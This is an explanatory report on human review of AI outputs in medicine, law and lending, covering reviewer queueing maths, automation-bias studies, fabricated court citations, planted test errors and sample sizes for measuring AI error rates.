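After one missed day, the doctor who receives 18 cases a day has 18 extra cases and clears them in three days. The doctor who receives 23 a day needs 23 days to catch up. After a five-day week of leave, the first doctor needs three working weeks to catch up and the second needs 23. *Slack Is Needed to Solve the Shortage of Nurses* applies the same reasoning to clinical staff and plots patients' waiting times against how fully nurses and doctors are occupied.

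### How AI can save work and lengthen the wait

Uneven review times make a queue longer, even if the average review time stays the same. With AI assistance, most drafts need only a quick check, but a few fail and come back for a lot of correction. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), AI assistance can therefore reduce the average human time per task while increasing the average wait.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Four cases arrive per hour, and without AI each takes exactly ten minutes. With AI, nine cases in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 50, so the average falls to 8.6 minutes. For a single reviewer with random arrivals, the wait before a review starts is:

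**average wait = arrival rate × average of (review time)² ÷ (2 × (1 − utilisation))**

Squaring the case times gives the 50-minute cases a very large weight, so the average wait rises from 10 minutes to about 21. This happens even though the reviewer has 14% less work, and a manager who measured only minutes per case would see an improvement.

### Reviewers who have another job

Doctors and lawyers usually review in separate sessions, while the formulas describe a reviewer who is always available. A case that arrives at a random time waits, on average, half the gap between sessions before anyone looks at it. With one session a week, the average wait is three and a half days, even if no other cases are in the queue.

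Emergencies also cancel some sessions. If the doctor loses one session in ten, the average service rate falls from 24 cases a day to 21.6. The doctor can still keep up with 18 arrivals a day, though waits are longer. With 23 arrivals a day, the queue grows by 1.4 cases daily, or about 300 over a 220-day working year, while the rota still shows capacity for 24.

Absences tend to coincide because colleagues take leave during the same school holidays and catch flu at the same time of year. A bad flu season also brings in more patients, so the AI drafts more notes when fewer doctors can check them.

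Doctors may also pay less attention to AI late in a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a Nature Medicine study of SHAKED, a tool that uses several language models to suggest decisions to emergency doctors. Over four weeks, researchers followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one with the tool and one without. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each extra hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened the tool for 70% of patients in the first hour would open it for about 19% seven hours later.

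The tool's quality doesn't explain the decline, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the later hours of a shift may also be busier, and some of the decline over four weeks could be due to novelty wearing off. Syfrah (2025) reproduces what appears to be the same study's registry entry, which describes an observational comparison of two wings at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel.

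SHAKED was also optional, whereas a doctor usually has to approve a drafted note before it enters the record. A tired doctor still has to open the draft, but may sign it without reading it properly. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about review, though it gives a hospital some reason to make the small change of putting review sessions early in a shift.

### Sharing reviewers between teams

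Suppose two clinics each have a reviewer with room for 24 cases a day and 23 arriving. If the clinics merge their queues, the average time is:

**average time with two reviewers = 1 ÷ (service rate per reviewer × (1 − utilisation²))**

This comes to about half a day instead of a full day, with no extra staff. If one reviewer misses a day, the other finishes 24 of the 46 cases, which leaves 22. The two then clear two extra cases a day and catch up in 11 days instead of 23.

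Pooling works because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog. *Analysis of the Waiting Time in Clinic Registration of Patients with Appointments* simulated a clinic with booked patients and walk-ins, and found that in most cases a shared queue served more patients than separate queues for each doctor. The exceptions came when walk-ins outnumbered booked patients two to one and few booked patients missed their appointments.

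The drawback of a shared queue is extra coordination, as *Patient coordination during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Amsterdam region* points out. Someone has to run the queue, and the reviewers have to be able to do one another's work. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a mathematical model of passing cases from AI to people, assumes interchangeable experts, though its results extend to experts with different skills if those skills are nested. Underwriters' skills are close to nested, because a senior underwriter can usually decide anything a junior one can. A cardiologist's and a dermatologist's skills aren't, so they could share simple patient messages but not each other's difficult cases.

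Pooling also sends cases to reviewers who don't know them. If opening an unfamiliar record adds a minute to each five-minute review, each reviewer's service rate falls from 24 cases a day to 20, and two reviewers can no longer keep up with 46 cases a day.

### Which case goes first?

When some cases can't wait, the usual answer is to review them first. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models this for software that flags urgent scans to a radiologist. The radiologist drops an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, so the flagged scans move as if the others weren't there. If all cases take equally long on average, the times are:

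**flagged cases = 1 ÷ (service rate − flagged arrivals)**

**other cases = service rate ÷ ((service rate − flagged arrivals) × (service rate − all arrivals))**

In the queue with 23 arrivals a day, if the software flags five, those take about 25 minutes on average and the other 18 take 1.3 days. If it flags 15, those take 53 minutes and the remaining eight take 2.7 days. The overall average is one day either way, because priority only moves the delay from one group of patients to another.

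An urgent case that the AI fails to flag waits longer than it would with no priority rule, because flagged cases go ahead of it. To limit this danger, *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a maximum waiting time, after which an X-ray goes to the front of the list, so that new urgent cases can't delay it indefinitely. This works well if few cases reach the limit, and in the paper's simulation the radiologist cleared the whole list every 24 hours. In a permanently overloaded queue, nearly every case would eventually pass the limit, and the flags would lose most of their effect.

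Hospitals also have to decide whether an urgent case should interrupt a review or wait until it ends. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) models both options. Finishing a five-minute review delays the urgent patient by five minutes at most. A lawyer halfway through a long contract might do better to stop for an urgent request, but would then have to find their place again.

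Law firms have deadlines, so reviewing the filing due soonest is sensible while there is time for everything. When there isn't, a reviewer who follows this rule can spend the day on filings that are nearly late and finish each one just after its deadline. It would be better to ask the court for more time on one filing and finish the others on time.

### When there are more cases than hours

When cases arrive faster than reviewers can finish them, the queue grows no matter what order they are reviewed in. If the organisation can't add review hours, it can hold the extra cases, release them unchecked, review a smaller share of cases or slow the AI, and each option harms different people.

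| Choice | Reply to a patient | Brief due in court tonight | Loan application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the case | The patient may get sicker while waiting | The client may lose the right to file | The applicant may lose the house they wanted to buy |
| Release it unchecked | The patient may follow bad advice | The client's case suffers, the other side chases false citations, and the lawyer risks punishment | The applicant bears a wrong refusal, and the lender bears most of the loss from a wrong approval |
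| Lower coverage | Patients outside the checked group bear the missed errors | The bar association's opinion rules this out for filings, so clients with other work get fewer checks | Applicants and the lender share the errors in unchecked files |
| Slow the AI | Patients wait for a reply written by hand, and doctors have to write it | The client or the firm pays for more hours of drafting | Applicants wait for an underwriter, and the lender loses some business |

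Holding a case for review is safe only if the delay does no harm. *SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, compares the expected wait with the time in which someone could still easily undo the action. If the wait is longer, escalation comes too late, even if the queue is stable. The paper lists several remedies, which are adding reviewers, escalating fewer cases, blocking that kind of action, or refusing by default.

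Refusing by default is safe for a payment that looks fraudulent but not for a patient who needs surgery. California's SB 1120 also prohibits health insurers from letting software refuse care by default as medically unnecessary.

Planning to review a smaller share of cases is better than releasing whatever is left at the end of the day, because the organisation can decide in advance which cases go unchecked. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes software that does this automatically. It produces a set of plausible answers for each case and sends the case to a person unless the set contains exactly one answer. If too many cases go to reviewers, the software raises the permitted error rate, which shrinks the sets so that fewer cases need a person. Managers can then at least see the effect of the staff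 shortage in the permitted error rate and object to it.

If nobody decides how to handle the excess cases, reviewers may simply hurry. Suppose 30 cases arrive on a day with room for 24. Cutting each review from five minutes to three and a half clears them all, and waiting times will look excellent even though each case gets less attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when three conditions hold: volume persistently exceeds capacity, reviewers or their employers take the blame for errors, and outsiders can add material with little effort. It cites a study of scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. A hospital can cap its own AI drafts, but it has less control over how many messages patients send with AI's help.

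Hurrying can be rational. When 23 cases are waiting, spending one more minute on the current case adds 23 minutes to their combined wait. *Queue & AI* makes the point formally, showing that scrutinising any one draft causes more delay when the queue is congested. The calculation works only if the organisation also counts the errors that shorter checks let through, which are much harder to see than a queue.

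### Sending fewer cases when the queue is long

A fixed escalation rule does not adjust for how busy the reviewers are. *Operating Imperfect AI* models each escalated case as having a fixed labour cost and adding to a delay cost that can rise more steeply as the queue lengthens. A case may therefore be worth sending to a reviewer when the queue is short but not when it is long.

Lykouris and Weng (2024) worked out a rule for this in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They studied social media, and cite figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In their model, software immediately keeps or removes each post and may also send it to a person, who can reverse the decision. Because this review is retrospective, a wrong decision does harm until someone corrects it.

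The first results show why two simple policies fail. Suppose one post arrives every hour and the only reviewer takes two hours on average to review one. Even with ideal use of the reviewer, half the posts go unreviewed. Sending the reviewer no posts doubles the expected harm compared with ideal use. Sending every post makes the queue grow until the reviewer reaches posts only after people have stopped looking at them, and the expected harm is at least a third above the ideal.

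Their own rule compares the expected harm of leaving a post unreviewed with the current queue:

**send the post if: weight × expected harm per hour × hours in view ≥ similar posts already waiting**

If the left side comes to 12, the software sends the post for review when 12 or fewer similar posts are waiting and otherwise relies on its own decision. In the worst case, the extra harm from the two simple policies grows in proportion to the time posts stay in view. Under the queue-based rule, it grows at most with the square root of that time, so if posts stay up 100 times as long, the worst-case extra harm is about 10 times as great instead of 100.

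Lykouris and Weng also simulated a review team that repeatedly shrank from nine people to two. The extra harm from their rule stayed close to zero. All five alternatives did much worse, including one that knew the arrival rates and staffing levels in advance but ignored the current queue. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it set its escalation rule from the monthly rota without checking the current queue.

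The rule has a weakness when the software is still learning from reviewers' decisions. In one example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. The text queue is always longer, so reviewers never get to the videos, and the software never learns to remove them. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a separate queue that reviewers take from first. It holds one post at a time, of a type for which the software's predictions are uncertain. A hospital that always put urgent messages first could have the same problem with errors in routine ones. Some review time has to go to categories that would otherwise get none.

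The results come from proofs and simulations, not measurements from a working platform, and the model fits professional cases imperfectly. In the model, a bad post does the same harm every hour, but a late brief does nearly all its harm at the deadline, and an untreated infection can suddenly become dangerous. The model's reviewers also never make mistakes, however long the queue is.

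## How many AI errors do busy experts catch?

The number of errors that expert review stops depends on how many of them reach an expert and how many the expert then notices:

**share of all errors caught = share of errors that reach a reviewer × detection rate**

Suppose doctors check every AI draft and notice 40% of the errors. The other 60% go out with a doctor's approval. If the doctors check only the riskiest 5% of drafts, and those contain half the errors, the same 40% detection rate catches 20% of all errors. Checking every draft catches twice as many errors but takes about twenty times the work.

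Managers choose the coverage, but they rarely know the detection rate because reviewers can't record the errors they miss. Researchers measure it by giving experts AI outputs that the researchers know are wrong. In three such experiments, the experts corrected between a fifth and just under three-fifths of these outputs.

### What experts do with a wrong answer

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, a task many doctors now do every day. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the edits removed the errors.

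*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026), participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI that got steadily worse. They had been told the AI was 96% accurate, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

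| Task | Reviewers | Wrong AI outputs | Share of wrong outputs corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient messages | 20 primary care doctors | 4 of 18 | 33% |
| Mammograms | Inexperienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | 20% |
| Mammograms | Moderately experienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | 25% |
| Mammograms | Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | 46% |
| Heart sounds | 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students | All of the last 10 | 58% |

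The heart-sound figure may be the worst, even though it looks the best, because there were only two possible answers and someone who ignored the AI and tossed a coin would have scored 50%. The radiologists had more categories to choose from, and at every level of experience they rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience helped them resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with one.

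In the message study, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, so no single difficult draft explains the low detection rate. Only one doctor caught all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Doctors seem much more selective in real clinics. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers live pilots in which doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. But a high editing rate doesn't establish a high detection rate, because a doctor can change the greeting, cut a paragraph and still leave the wrong advice in place. A doctor answering a real patient may also know something that exposes the error, which the doctors in the simulation could not have known.

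In the heart-sound study, average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. By the end, the AI had been wrong ten times in a row while showing a picture of a different recording from the one playing. Yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable, and only 18 said they had noticed when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital that relies on individual users to report a failing tool may not learn of the problem for a long time.

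Schlicker and colleagues recruited 18 students, 19 doctors in training and only 11 experienced doctors, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants could replay each sound as often as they liked and had no patients waiting. But they had no medical history to draw on, and few real tools will go from 90% accuracy to zero in 40 cases.

### Why experts give way to the machine

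*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to. In an error of commission, the expert follows bad advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, the expert fails to act because the AI did not prompt it. The doctors who accepted wrong heart-sound advice made errors of commission. Approving the draft reply that failed to ask a nauseous patient about pregnancy would have been an error of omission. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because a draft can leave out something important even when every sentence in it is true.

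The heart-sound study shows errors of commission unusually directly. Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. Their first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, so some people changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

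Self-doubt may be part of the reason. In this group, participants' confidence in their own first answers fell as the AI got worse, even though their accuracy did not, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI. It is reasonable for a doctor who keeps disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate machine to suspect that the mistakes are their own. Similarly, Mahdavi (2026) found that cardiologists with more confidence in AI tools in general needed more confidence in their own diagnosis to disregard an AI.

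In two online experiments by Vinas, Blanco and Matute, described by Khusainov (2026) in the Russian outlet Medical Insider, many doctors kept following an AI's classification of patients when the outcomes contradicted it. The 223 doctors imagined treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. The AI sorted the fictional patients into those more and less likely to respond, and the doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered. In one experiment, participants failed to recognise that the drug did not work.

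A fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer persuasive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons graded five language models on 15 complex heart-surgery cases, then could revise their grades after seeing expert answers. They changed 7.6% of all ratings from yes to no and 2.6% from no to yes. They had been too generous about three times as often as too harsh, even though grading the AI was their only task.

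The law may also push doctors to accept AI recommendations. According to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who believes this has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, especially near the end of a clinic, when overruling it would also mean writing a justification.

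### Experts also reject good advice

Experts don't always follow the AI's recommendation, even when it is correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of which showed a severely narrowed aortic valve. Working alone, they misdiagnosed about 21% of the severe cases. The AI gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but the misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly when the cardiologists could see its output. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, which they continued to misdiagnose despite the AI's prompts.

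Reviewers also do harm when they overrule correct answers, and that harm can outweigh the benefit of catching errors. In the first block of the heart-sound study, the AI judged nine in ten sounds correctly, while participants averaged about eight. Even if participants never caught the AI's one error, they must have overruled roughly one in ten of its correct answers. With an AI that accurate, patients would have done better without the review, at least on this narrow task.

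Doctors often still do better with AI than without it. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors used written scan reports to classify fatty deposits in neck arteries. With help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88, but 33 of their 800 readings changed from right to wrong. A hospital might accept that trade-off, but it shouldn't assume that junior doctors will catch the model's remaining errors.

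### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The high error rate in the experiments with planted errors probably makes reviewers look better at catching mistakes than they would be in practice. Roughly a quarter of the outputs in the message and mammogram studies were wrong, so an attentive reader would soon have had reason to be suspicious. When a system is wrong once in a hundred cases, a reviewer can work all morning without finding an error.

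Reviewers can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they reason sensibly. Suppose a reviewer notices something slightly odd in a draft, and such oddities are ten times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If 20% of drafts are wrong, the oddity raises the odds of an error from 1:4 to 10:4, or a 71% chance. If only 1% are wrong, it raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, or a chance of about 9%. The reviewer could reasonably check the draft thoroughly in the first case and dismiss the same oddity as a probable false alarm in the second.

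In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how often working radiologists miss cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Because the images were the same, the difference came from the setting and what the readers expected to find.

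Reviewers may catch a smaller share of AI errors as the software improves and errors become rarer. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 drafts and catch 88% of errors when errors are common, but 70% when they are rare. If the AI gets 1,000 drafts wrong, reviewers catch 880 and miss 120. If a better model gets 100 wrong, they catch 70 and miss 30. Patients are safer with the better model even though the reviewers have become less alert, but the reviewers spend nearly the same number of hours to catch far fewer errors.

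Bank analysts have a similar problem, with about 25 alerts for every report of suspicious activity. An analyst who has closed 24 false alarms has good statistical reason to expect the next alert to be false too.

Attention can also decline with time, whatever the error rate. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had volunteers watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Watching a pointer is much duller than reading medical notes, but approving a 60th acceptable draft in one afternoon may be nearly as dull.

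### Does time pressure make it worse?

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* repeats the common claim that clinicians rely too heavily on automated advice when their mental load is high, but does not test it.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) varied time pressure in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Participants screened X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, some alone and some with advice from an automated aid. When the advice came before they inspected the image, having less time reduced performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, having less time reduced performance only for those working alone. Participants with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done by itself.

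This supports the common view that rushing lowers accuracy, but doctors don't read messages in nine seconds under laboratory instructions. The FDA's small cytology study found almost no relation between speed and accuracy, but it doesn't settle the question either. A fast reader may be skilled rather than careless, so comparing fast and slow readers is a poor way to learn how having less time affects the same person.

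Checking AI output might also tire reviewers even when they aren't rushed. Gong, Bang and Lee call this work "verification burden" in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*. Their systematic review covers 21 studies with 2,885 health workers, but each of its combined estimates uses only two or three studies.

The most encouraging results are for software that drafts notes from conversations. Clinicians reported less effort and less time pressure with it, and Gong and colleagues rate the evidence for this lighter workload as moderate certainty. They rate the evidence on burnout as low certainty. The odds of burnout roughly halved on average, but the range they expect in a new setting runs from a 94% fall to nearly a fourfold rise. Most of the participants were volunteers who had adopted the software early and presumably wanted it to work.

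The evidence on diagnostic imaging and decision support is mixed and of very low certainty. Radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with one AI tool and 15.7 minutes without it, and their workload did not fall. An alert system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised clinicians' scores on a standard workload questionnaire from 43 to 57.

None of the 21 studies measured verification burden or automation bias with a validated instrument, so the review can't establish whether checking tires doctors or makes them miss errors. A lower workload score or a shorter review time could mean that doctors have stopped checking.

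### What fabricated citations can and cannot prove

Court filings with invented citations show that checking sometimes fails completely. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher and lecturer, keeps a public database of legal decisions about such filings. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

An early and famous entry in Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six non-existent decisions produced by ChatGPT. According to the database, when the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023.

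Lawyers' second check isn't always better than their first, even when they have a court's attention. Masnick (2026) describes how lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the database's cases involve people representing themselves, so they do not involve a failure of expert review. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn) divides the American cases up to October 2025 into 114 involving lawyers or paralegals and 160 involving self-represented people. A separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 entries in October 2026. By its provisional count, 64% concern people or companies without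 a lawyer and 18% concern lawyers. Some of the entries are only suspected uses of AI.

Even a complete list of the fake citations lawyers have filed would not show what share they catch, because nobody counts the ones they remove before filing. Suppose 400 filings with fake citations reach the courts in three months. If AI had put fake citations into 500 drafts, lawyers caught them in only 20%, but if it had put them into 40,000, lawyers caught them in 99%. Charlotin's database would look the same in both cases.

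The database is also incomplete. It includes a fake citation only if an opponent or judge notices it, the court addresses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. It is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court, so dividing its total by the number of filings would not give a failure rate for AI-assisted work.

The same problem affects comparisons between firms. Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the law firms and offices involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Small firms often have heavy caseloads and little support staff, so they may have less time to check. But the proportion of AI-assisted filings that come from small firms is unknown. If it is also about 90%, small firms are no worse at checking than large ones.

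Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before but have fewer fabricated cases to miss. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering.

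Academic publishing allows a better count, because researchers can look up every reference whether or not anyone complained about it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 fabricated citations appeared in 2025. Since only some of the 111 million references date from that year, the rate in 2025 must have been above 0.13%. Checks by preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of the fabrications. Courts could do a similar audit by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings.

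### Lending

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment in which online participants predicted whether borrowers would repay, with a statistical risk score to help them. Participants could not reliably judge how accurate the score was, and they did not rely on it more when it performed better. Their predictions were also less accurate than the score alone.

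The participants were members of the public, so professional underwriters might well do better. Underwriters know what a suspicious bank statement looks like and have their employer's money at stake. But their feedback is slow and incomplete, since a lender seldom learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The doctors in the unproven-drug experiments learned the outcome immediately and still had trouble seeing that the AI was wrong.

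Doctors caught a third of the errors in patient messages. For now, a bank has little reason to assume that its staff catch a larger share, but it could test them to find out.

### Remedies

Hiding the AI's answer until the expert has reached one independently is the most obvious remedy for automation bias, but it did not improve accuracy in the heart-sound study. When all the advice was wrong, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice at once. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The luggage experiment was slightly more favourable, because receiving advice after inspection seemed to protect people from the effect of time pressure.

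Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer may still help doctors keep their skills, and it records what they thought before the AI influenced them. But a doctor who must write a reply before seeing the AI's draft has already done the work the draft was supposed to save. For most drafting tasks, a hospital could require this in only a small share of cases.

Software can display its sources beside each answer so that the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians ranked AI answers to 315 medical cases. One model could search guidelines and use other tools, and the physicians could see it doing so. They ranked its answer first in 49% of cases, compared with 32% for the same model without tools and 19% for an older model.

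The physicians also sometimes ranked it first when it was wrong. The study measured how much they trusted the answers, not whether they could find the errors. A reviewer who trusts more may check less. An earlier study of biased diagnostic AI, reported in MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that explanations did not significantly reduce the harm wrong predictions did to clinicians' accuracy.

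Evidence is most useful when it settles a narrow factual question, such as whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published Hicks's guide, offers free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records. A search of those records won't find a made-up case, however tired the lawyer is. The records have to be independent of the AI, since the lawyers in *Mata* had AI-generated "copies" of their cases. A lawyer must still read the real cases to see whether they support the argument.

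**Planting test cases.** An organisation can slip outputs with known errors into the review queue and count how many its reviewers catch. Airports do something similar when they project images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The hidden mammograms in the 2013 study show that a hospital can do this with working specialists, and it is the only remedy here that also measures the detection rate:

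**estimated detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ planted errors reviewed**

If reviewers catch 14 of 40 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 35%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between 20% and 50%. At five minutes each, the 40 reviews take three hours and 20 minutes. The software must intercept every planted draft that a reviewer approves, or a real patient will receive bad advice.

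Planted cases may also improve attention by making errors less rare. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. Brief practice periods with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit carried over into later periods when targets were rare. The participants searched laboratory images, so it is uncertain how well this would work for long documents. Planted errors that are too easy to spot would also overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. A hospital could avoid that by reusing real errors that its doctors had caught earlier.

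Mackworth's results suggest that reviewers should take frequent breaks, and cytology regulation already limits how many slides someone may read in a day. The best evidence from real screening gives less support for shorter sessions. In England, two people read each woman's mammograms, often working through a batch in the same order, so both may be tired when they reach the same women. In a trial covering about 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) had one reader work through the batch in a different order. If attention fell sharply during a batch, this should have increased the number of cancers found, but it made no significant difference.

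Trained readers with a well-organised task may hold their attention better than volunteers watching a pointer. The problem for doctors who check drafts between patients is interruption, because they already work in short sessions and lose their place each time. Cutting an uninterrupted hour of review into six ten-minute pieces could make their work worse.

**A second reviewer.** If two people each notice a third of errors, and they miss different ones, together they catch:

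**1 − (1 − 1/3)² = 56%**

A second review doubles the cost and usually helps less than expected, because readers tend to miss the same errors, such as sentences that are plausible but wrong. The second reader may also check less carefully after seeing a colleague's approval, much as the first did after seeing a polished draft, so it helps to hide the first reader's verdict.

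## How many cases must be sampled to measure the AI's error rate?

An organisation can estimate how often its AI is wrong by having experts check a random sample of outputs. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many cases they check, rather than on the percentage checked. Rules often set a percentage anyway, such as the 10% of closed loans that Fannie Mae's lenders usually re-examine.

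Suppose two lenders each check 10% of their loans and find errors in 5% of the files they read. One closed 20,000 loans, so it checked 2,000 and can be fairly confident that its true error rate is between 4% and 6%. The other closed 600, so it checked 60 and found three errors. Its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

### Margins of error

The usual formula is:

**margin of error = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ cases sampled)**

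The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if a lender drew many such samples, about 95% of the resulting ranges would include the true rate. The total number of loans doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only when the sample is a large part of the total, and even then not by much. At an error rate of 5%, a sample of 400 has a margin of 2.1 percentage points if it comes from millions of loans and 2.0 points if it comes from 4,000.

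Rearranging the formula gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

**cases to sample = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ margin²**

Nobody knows the error rate beforehand, so a cautious planner assumes 50%, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of error of 2 percentage points, the sample size is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.0004, or about 2,400 cases. EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation*, a guide for lawyers who handle electronic evidence, simplifies this to 1 ÷ margin², which gives 2,500.

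| Expected error rate | Margin | Cases to sample | Hours at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±5 points | 384 | 32 |
| 50% | ±2 points | 2,401 | 200 |
| 50% | ±1 point | 9,604 | 800 |
| 5% | ±2 points | 456 | 38 |
| 5% | ±1 point | 1,825 | 152 |
| 2% | ±0.5 points | 3,012 | 251 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. A margin of 2 points is fine for an error rate near 50%, but if the rate is near 2%, the range runs from zero to 4%, which is too wide to be much use. The formula also becomes unreliable when the sample contains fewer than about ten errors. Exact methods, which most statistical software includes, work better for such samples.

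The sample has to come from the outputs whose error rate the organisation wants to know. If software sends doubtful cases to a clinician and releases the rest, checking a random sample of all drafts won't give the error rate of the released ones. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes how to use expert evaluations to choose a release rule that keeps errors below a set limit. The experts have to evaluate the answers that the rule would release, and an evaluation made at one confidence threshold generally can't be reused for another.

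### When the reviewers find no errors

A clean sample doesn't prove that the AI makes no errors. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases, the chance that *n* random cases are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

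**95% upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n**

If 300 random cases are all correct, the organisation can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% (3/300). Statisticians call this the rule of three. An AI with an error rate of exactly 1% would produce 300 correct cases in a row only 4.9% of the time.

If a lawyer tests a tool on ten contract summaries and finds them all correct, the exact upper limit on the tool's error rate, at 95% confidence, is 26%. The limit falls to about 5% if 60 summaries are all correct.

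If reviewers find errors, they need a larger sample to show that the rate is below 1%: about 475 cases with one error, 630 with two or 775 with three. They should fix the sample size in advance, because a team that restarts its count after each error will eventually reach 300 correct cases in a row, whatever the true error rate is.

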